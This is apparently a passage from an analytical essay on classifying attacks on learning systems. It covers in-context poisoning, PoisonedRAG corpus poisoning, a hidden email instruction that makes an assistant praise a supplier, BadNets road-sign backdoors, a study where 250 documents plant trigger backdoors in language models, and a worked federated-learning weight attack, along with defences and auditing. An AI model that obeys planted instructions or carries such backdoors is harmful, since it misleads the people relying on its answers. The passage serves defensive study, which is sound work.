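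Another difference is that a language model's answers can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas gradient descent that averages over a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with training on the same examples in LLaMA-7B, and found that the two affected the model's outputs differently. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis". Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

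These are good objections to the comparison with gradient descent, but they don't rule out learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the models use a method that also accounts for the curvature of the error. That would still be a learning algorithm whose data an attacker could corrupt, as with SpamBayes, which doesn't use gradient descent either.

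*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) raises a more basic doubt, since its analysis suggests that in-context learning consists more of identifying a task than of learning it. The analysis assumes that the original training data mixed many hidden tasks. On this account, the shop's model could already separate complaints from questions, and the examples only indicated which sorting the shop wanted. But many ordinary learners also select one classifier from a fixed range of possibilities, so the difference may be one of degree.

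Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) lists four, including inference about hidden concepts and implicit optimisation. Defenders cannot realistically wait for researchers to agree before classifying an attack.

### The argument that they are exploratory

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a language model with fixed weights is a fixed function of the whole prompt, so it needs no theory of in-context learning. In the notation from the introduction, the corrupted examples are part of the input $x_t$. The weights $s_t$ are the same before and after the reply, and the update rule $U$ never runs, so the harm can't depend on a changed state. If the next request leaves out the corrupted examples, the model sorts messages normally again.

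On this view, the attack resembles evasion. A doctored image also changes a classifier's internal signals before the classifier outputs the wrong label, and that change is not usually called learning. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves note that, in their setup, learning a particular task just means evaluating the trained model.

A more general result seems to favour the causative side at first. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a block consisting of an attention layer followed by an ordinary neural network, whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output without a certain piece of text, and $a + \delta$ its output with the text included. The text then has the same effect as adding

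$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to the weights, because $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + \delta)$. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to more realistic blocks.

This mathematical equivalence does not mean that every prompt retrains the model. The model never calculates $\Delta W$, and the matrix can be different for each token that the model processes. The formula also holds for any text, even if the model's weights are still random. If the equivalence made an attack causative, every hostile prompt would be causative, including a misspelled advertisement sent to a spam filter built on a language model.

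"Exploratory" is the more useful label for examples that appear in only one request, since there is nothing to repair afterwards. The label fits less well when a service keeps the examples in a shared prompt, because they continue to affect other people's requests until somebody removes them.

### PoisonedRAG

Retrieved documents raise the same problem on a larger scale. In a retrieval-augmented system, software has usually converted each text in a collection, called the corpus, into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, and the language model bases its answer on the few texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's.

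In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds texts to the collection that the system searches. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that the attacker cannot change the question or the search software. A page that repeats the terms of a likely question can still push legitimate evidence out of the results.

The best-known attack is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and needs texts that the software will retrieve and the model will follow. In the simpler version, each text is the question followed by a short passage, written by another language model, that supports the false answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", one passage describes Tim Cook leaving Apple to take the job. The attacker does not need to read the corpus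 or query the system.

Zou and colleagues tested this on a corpus of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, with five malicious texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97 of the 100 target questions. The success rate fell to 69% when the question was removed from the front of each malicious text, and to 3% when the text contained only the question.

Five texts make up about 0.0002% of that corpus, but this share is a poor measure of the danger. The software retrieved five texts per question, and on average 96% of them came from the attacker. The attacker therefore controlled almost all the evidence on the chosen question and almost none on other subjects. The malicious ratings about wags gave the attackers the same advantage.

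### Later tests and defences

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B with questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from more than one document. Five malicious texts per question raised the number of replies containing the false answer from 17 to 96 out of 100. TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious texts and then checks the rest against the model's own knowledge, reduced that number to 32.

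These counts include replies that mention the false answer only to reject it, so the figure of 32 may understate how well TrustRAG worked. But Dahal and Xiong could not establish whether it preserved correct answers to ordinary questions. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of replies endorsing the false answer from 35% to 61% when there was one malicious text per question.

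Detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the search scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one malicious text per question, but none of the 96 that used five. Presumably, the malicious texts no longer stood out when they filled the results. Defences against a poisoned task in continual learning had the same difficulty.

Commercial systems usually search more carefully than the one in the original experiment, cutting documents into short chunks and using a second model, a reranker, to reorder the search results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that these two steps reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate against GPT-4o from 88% to 13% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But an attack they designed for such systems, in which each chunk is persuasive by itself, succeeded 92% of the time, so chunking and reranking are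 weak protection against an attacker who expects them.

### A lasting document and a one-reply instruction

How long the text remains available matters a lot to a defender. Suppose an attacker edits a company's internal wiki to say that refunds need no approval, and the company's assistant searches the wiki before it answers. Any employee who asks about refunds may get the wrong answer until somebody corrects the page. Now suppose the attacker instead sends one employee an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to praise a certain supplier, and the assistant does so when the employee asks for a summary. The attack ends with that summary if the assistant has no memory and nobody opens the email with it again.

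The stage split puts both attacks at inference time, and NIST lists both under indirect prompt injection, but they need different defences. Vassilev and colleagues mention filtering instructions out of third-party text and training models to give some sources more authority than others. Filtering might stop the email, but the sentence about refunds contains no instruction to filter out. The company would do better to restrict who can edit the page and to check answers against its refund policy.

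The repairs also differ. After the email attack, only the bad summary has to be discarded, but in the wiki case the company has to find and correct the page. Dahal and Xiong tested the equivalent repair on Natural Questions, where five malicious texts per question had introduced the false answer into 90 replies. When they removed those texts from the retrieved evidence and ran the model again, the false answer disappeared from 87 of the 90.

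How long a text lasts does not depend on whether it is an instruction or a false statement. Zou and colleagues also put direct instructions in the Wikipedia corpus that told the model to give a certain answer to a certain question, and these succeeded 62% of the time. Conversely, an email could contain a false statement that the assistant reads only once.

The influence axis separates the wiki page from the email only if the corpus is part of the learner. The assistant searches the corpus much as an agent searches its memory, so the same question arises for both. Editing the wiki is causative if the corpus belongs to the learned state, and exploratory if the retrieved text is just more input. Dahal and Xiong call the attack poisoning even though they describe the corpus as part of the model's input. Zou and colleagues also call it poisoning, while stressing that they do not poison the training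 data of the language model or the retriever.

### Where the learner ends

If a system's state is defined broadly enough, every attack becomes causative. Any system with output $g(x, s)$ can be given a larger state $s' = (s, x)$ that includes the current input. Reading the input then updates the state, so a doctored image or a misspelled spam message changes $s'$, and no attack remains exploratory. *Nested Learning* (2025), which studies the design of learning systems, defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from any given context. That definition may be useful for its purpose, but a defender who applied it to attacks would come close to classifying them all as causative.

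The axis therefore needs a limit on what counts as the learner. The table applies three possible limits to the same cases.

| Case | Weights only | Anything that outlasts the session | Anything the system itself updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples in one request | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Hidden instruction in an email, read once | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory |
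| False page that an attacker adds to the corpus | Exploratory | Causative | Exploratory |
| False web page that the system copies into its corpus | Exploratory | Causative | Causative |
| False memory that an agent writes | Exploratory | Causative | Causative |
| Altered road sign | Exploratory | Causative | Exploratory |

Counting only changes to the weights as causative is the easiest limit to apply, because an investigator can compare the weights before and after an attack. It also treats every prompt as an input, which avoids the dispute over in-context learning. But it puts a wiki page that misleads a whole company for six months in the same class as one bad summary. It also fits learners without weights poorly, as the section on agents' memories explained. Anyone who stretches "weights" to include SpamBayes's word counts will find it hard to explain why a stored document shouldn't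 count too.

The causative label could apply to anything that outlasts the session. A defender could then use it to recognize that there may be something to repair, and it would separate the wiki page from the email. But things outside the system can last too. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. A real sign with stickers on it could stay by the road for months and be misclassified by every passing car, yet this is ordinary evasion because no learner has changed.

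Counting only what the system stores would treat an attack through a live web page differently from one through a saved copy of the same page. The word "session" also causes difficulties, because an agent may work on one task for weeks in a single session. Under this limit, the attack on batch statistics in the previous section would be exploratory because the distortion lasted for only one batch, even though it harmed other users.

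Another definition counts an attack as causative if it changes anything the system itself updates. This is closest to the Berkeley group's idea of learning as something a system does with data. It excludes the road sign and includes retraining, memory writes and batch statistics. But it makes the class depend on how a document reached the corpus. If the system's software copies a false page from the web, the attack is causative, but if an attacker uploads the same page directly, it is exploratory, even though the wrong answers and the repair are the same. The exploratory label is also debatable, since the software still has to index the uploaded page.

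Conversations also make this limit hard to apply. The software adds each message and tool result to the text the model reads next. An agent might read a hidden instruction at the third step of a task and follow it at the tenth, after the system itself has updated the context seven times. Under a strict reading, this attack would be causative, even though the instruction disappears when the task ends.

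Combining the last two limits fits these cases better. The learned state is then whatever the system holds and applies to other requests, whoever put it there. This includes the corpus, the service's shared examples, memories and batch statistics, but not a single prompt or a road sign. It also includes the saved copy of a web page but not the live page, although both can give the same wrong answer to the same people. In that case, a defender learns more from asking who can change the page and how long the system will keep reading it.

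## Backdoors and directly altered weights

Most of the systems discussed so far either kept learning during use or processed text that was hard to separate from what they had learned. Neither difficulty arises when a developer trains a model once and then freezes it, and the influence axis and the stage split then classify nearly every attack the same way. They can still differ on backdoors, where the attacker acts both before and after release, and on directly altered weights, where the attacker may never touch the training data.

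### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one in a network that recognises American road signs:

1. The attacker copies some training photographs of stop signs and adds a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to each copy.
2. He labels the copies "speed limit" and puts them in the training set with the ordinary photographs.
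3. The network learns to recognise stop signs, but also learns that a yellow square means "speed limit".
4. The buyer tests the network on ordinary photographs, and it passes.
5. Once the network is in use, the attacker sticks a yellow note on a real stop sign.

The backdoored network mislabelled about 90% of the stop signs that had a yellow square on them. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. When the researchers put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a similar test with handwritten digits, a backdoored network made slightly fewer mistakes on clean images than one without a backdoor. An ordinary accuracy test therefore can't reliably detect a backdoor.

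A simplified classifier shows why the ordinary photographs do not cancel the poisoned ones. Let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the score for "speed limit" be

$$z = w \cdot x + v\,t, \qquad p = \sigma(z),$$

where $x$ are the other features of the image and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "speed limit". If it takes one gradient step per example, the trigger's weight changes by

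$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(y-p)\,t,$$

where $y$ is 1 for images labelled "speed limit" and $\eta$ is the step size. An ordinary photograph has $t = 0$, so it leaves $v$ alone. Every poisoned example raises $v$. Suppose that $\eta = 0.1$ and that the other features of a stop sign give a score of −4, or a 2% chance of "speed limit". If $w$ stays fixed, about 50 poisoned examples bring the chance to 50% for a stop sign with the trigger, whether the training set has a thousand other images or a million. Real networks don't separate the trigger from other features so neatly, and clean training can weaken a backdoor, but the example explains why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share.

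### One attack in two stages

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. They classify backdoor poisoning as a training-time attack, although the attacker must also get the trigger into an input after deployment. People classifying attacks by stage could reasonably disagree about whether backdoor poisoning belongs under training, deployment or both.

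A backdoor is causative on the influence axis. In the causative game of 2010, the attacker chooses both $A_T$, which shapes the training data, and $A_E$, which shapes the later inputs. A backdoor attacker uses $A_T$ to train the network to respond to the trigger and $A_E$ to present the trigger. A backdoor also passes the introduction's test for a causative attack, because a network trained without the poisoned photographs would have recognised the stop sign despite the yellow note.

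Backdoors are probably not the only attacks that need both kinds of control. In the red herring attack on Polygraph, the attacker put an irrelevant feature into the early copies of a worm and left it out of the later ones. Barreno and colleagues describe this as choosing both the training and evaluation distributions. The attack is almost a backdoor in reverse, since the absence of the feature lets the worm through.

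The attacker does not always have to supply the trigger. If the trigger is the name of a product, ordinary customers will type it, so the attacker needs to control only the training data. The network still learns the same kind of association as when the attacker supplies the trigger.

The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks is useful after an accident, too. A sticker can also make a network without a backdoor misread a stop sign, but the attacker must find a pattern that exploits a weakness the network already has. With a backdoor, he can choose almost any sticker, including an inconspicuous one. Both kinds of accident happen in deployment and may look the same in the car's records. An investigator could run the car's photograph of the sign through a second network trained on clean data. If that network also misreads the sign, the sticker probably exploits an ordinary weakness.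 If it reads the sign correctly, a backdoor becomes more likely, though some evasive patterns fool only the network they were designed for.

The repair depends on whether the attack was causative or exploratory. Removing the sticker ends an evasion at that junction, but a backdoored network will fail again wherever the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues mention poison forensics, which traces an error found in use back to the malicious training examples, so that the defender can remove them and retrain. Blocking inputs that contain the trigger also helps in the meantime, so a causative attack may call for a defence at deployment.

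### How many documents a language model needs

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that the success of a poisoning attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

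They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

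Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

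The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In the graphs that Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model ended with an increase of about 240 and the largest with between 400 and 500, so the larger model's additional clean text had not protected it.

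The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

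These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial assistant. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the models trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attacker also has to get the pages into the training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them. Someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer instead of adding more pages.

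### Why the Kearns and Li bound is so much higher

The Kearns and Li theorem from the introduction seems to lead to a very different conclusion. For an error rate of 10%, its threshold of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ is about 9.1% of the training examples, more than 50,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data above.

The proof by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, makes two different situations look the same to the learner. Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,100 messages labelled spam and 1,100 labelled ham. In each group, 900 messages are easy to recognise, 100 are about invoices and 100 are about parcels. There are two possible explanations:

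- Messages about invoices are really spam and those about parcels are really ham. The attacker has planted 100 messages about parcels labelled spam and 100 about invoices labelled ham.
- Messages about parcels are really spam and those about invoices are really ham. The attacker has planted the opposite 200 messages.

Under either explanation, the attacker controls 200 of the 2,200 messages, or 9.1%. The filter has to guess which explanation is right, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of the genuine spam and 10% of the genuine ham. More messages in the same proportions would not help, nor would a faster computer or a better algorithm.

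This theorem limits what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, but it does not imply that an attacker with a smaller share is harmless. Kearns and Li proved that for many simple kinds of rule, a learner with enough data and computing time can keep its error below $\varepsilon$ if the attacker's share is less than $\varepsilon/4$, or 2.5% for an error rate of 10%. But a learner could meet that guarantee and still have a backdoor.

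This is because they measure error over the inputs the learner normally receives. They point out that a learner can in effect ignore extremely unlikely examples, because these add almost nothing to its error rate. If one input in a million contains the trigger, getting every such input wrong raises a model's overall error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Souly and colleagues instead measured what happened when they deliberately supplied the trigger. By that measure, the attack could succeed completely while the ordinary error rate barely changed.

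Clean data also affect the attack differently in the two results. Genuine messages about invoices contradict the planted ones, so the attacker needs as many false examples as there are true ones. Ordinary web pages do not contradict the planted examples because they do not contain the trigger.

The Berkeley group's measure of security against causative attacks, the share of training data that the attacker controls, therefore works poorly for backdoors, though it is still sensible for attacks that try to lower overall accuracy. A defender who knows only that an attack is causative can't tell whether to worry about an attacker who controls 9% of the training data or one who controls 250 documents.

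### Changing the weights directly

An attacker with access to the model can change its parameters directly, without poisoning any data. Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer and sets some of the parameters by hand. They tested a version of this by training the road-sign network on poisoned photographs, finding groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, and multiplying the weights leading into them. A second user then retrained part of the network on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The table shows the resulting accuracy on those signs.

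| Factor applied to the weights | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The changes strengthened the backdoor but made the network worse at its ordinary task, so a large factor might reveal the attack.

Another method needs no access to the original training data. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes an attack by Liu and colleagues in which the attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons. The attacker then retrains the finished network on outside data containing the trigger, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The reported success rate was over 98%.

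The attacker may also be one of many participants in the training. In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the changes in its weights to a central server. If there are $n$ participants and participant $i$ sends the change $\Delta_i$, a simple server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

A participant who wants the shared model to have the weights $w^*$ can send

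$$\Delta_a = n\,(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{i \neq a}\Delta_i.$$

Suppose 100 participants share a model with one weight of 0.5, and the honest ones send changes of 0. An attacker who wants the weight to be 0.8 sends a change of 30. The average change is 0.3, so the weight becomes 0.8 in one round. A real attacker usually doesn't know the other participants' changes, but can ignore them if they are small.

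The server can prevent this simple attack by limiting the size of each change. With a limit of 0.01, the attacker moves the weight by only 0.0001 per round and needs 3,000 rounds, assuming that nobody moves it back. The server can also exclude changes that look unusual. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can design their changes to get past such checks, and that limiting the changes usually reduces accuracy somewhat. They also note that most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker stops taking part regularly.

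### Whether altered weights are causative

A supplier's edits to a finished model do not fit the early definition of a causative attack. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues requires "influence over the training data", although it also describes the class more loosely as "some measure of control over the training of the learner". The 2010 game cannot represent this attack, because its classifier is always $f = H(X)$, the result of running the defender's procedure on the training set, and the supplier replaces $f$ after that step.

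Calling the attack exploratory would be worse, because the supplier has changed the learner. NIST's scheme fits the attack better. Its training-time label is a little artificial if the supplier edits the weights after training, but the capability it lists as "model control" describes exactly what the attacker can do.

The requirement that a causative attack work through training data is awkward in federated learning. A dishonest participant can put mislabelled images in his own data, train honestly on them and send the resulting change to the server. He can also calculate the same change without any images. Both attacks send the server the same numbers and do the same damage to the shared model, but on a strict reading only the first is causative. Treating the participants' changes as the server's training data would make both attacks causative, but it would not cover the supplier who edits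 a model's weights directly.

The simplest repair is to call an attack causative if its harm depends on any change the attacker made to the learned state. The comparison between $s_t$ and $\tilde{s}_t$ still works if $\tilde{s}_t$ is the state the learner would have had without any interference from the attacker, rather than just without the attacker's data. This definition would also agree with the broader boundary suggested for documents and memories, which includes stored material regardless of who put it there.

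The wider definition is less precise, however. It covers an attacker who steals a password and replaces the model file, which is an ordinary computer break-in that could also be carried out against a spam filter with rules written by hand. Barreno treats causative attacks as special because they mislead the learning itself, which replacing a file does not do.

Vassilev and colleagues also include attacks in which someone fine-tunes their own copy of an open-weight model to remove its refusals. This changes the learned state, but the person who makes the change is also the model's user, and the developer's original copy is unaffected.

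The greatest cost is that the class no longer points to one family of defences. The table separates four routes to a changed learner.

| Route | Example | Defence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mislabelled photographs of stop signs | Screening the data, robust training |
| Learning procedure | Rigged random numbers during training | Control of the code and the computers that run it |
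| Updates from participants | One oversized change in federated learning | Limits on each change, robust averaging |
| Finished weights | A supplier edits the model file | Control over who can write the file, inspection of the model |

Vassilev and colleagues call rigging the random numbers used in training a recent supply-chain threat. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons. An attacker who controls which neurons are switched off can make the network worse at recognizing particular classes without changing any training examples or editing any weights by hand.

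The wider definition still seems preferable, because all four routes leave a changed model that can keep causing harm after the attacker has gone. But a defender should record the route as well as the class, because robust training, for example, does not protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards.

### What suppliers and auditors can do with stages

Classifying attacks by stage is often more practical for an organisation that buys models. Suppose one company publishes a general image model, a second fine-tunes it to read X-rays, and a hospital buys the result. The hospital later discovers that a small mark in the corner of an image makes the model report healthy lungs. If the hospital classifies the attack only as causative, it knows that somebody changed the model but not whom to contact.

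If each company kept a copy of the model it delivered, an auditor could test both copies with the mark. If the general model responded, that would point to the first company or its data. If only the fine-tuned copy responded, the auditor would examine the second company's work. If neither did, someone may have changed the model after delivery. The auditor needs finer stages than "training" and "deployment" for this search. The tests show where the backdoor appeared but not who was at fault, because the first company may have downloaded a poisoned web page despite being careful.

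Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained pre-trained models online and found that attackers could often have substituted backdoored ones. A cryptographic hash from a trusted source would help the hospital detect such a substitution by confirming that it received the file the supplier released. The hash would not show whether that file was safe, so it would not protect against a dishonest supplier.

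A customer could instead have a second trainer repeat the training and compare the results, which may expose a dishonest first trainer. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) takes this approach. Training normally involves random choices, so two honest trainers can produce different weights, which complicates the comparison. If both trainers use the same poisoned data, they may also produce the same backdoor.

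Testing before release lets the developer correct the model before customers make copies. Anthropic rightly argues that the order of events somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. But the defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

Some tests therefore search for the trigger by looking for a pattern that reliably makes a network misclassify many different images. Others train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, which can require thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues note that most such methods were designed for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger. A trigger that changes with the image, or one that depends on the meaning of a sentence, is harder to find. If a test finds a backdoor,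 the developer can remove the neurons involved or train the model further, then test it again.

A buyer who cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage it could do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted parts of a larger system. For example, a car could check a map of known stop signs before it drives through a junction. The map would help if the model misread a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, whether the cause was poisoned training photographs, altered weights or an ordinary mistake by a network with no backdoor.
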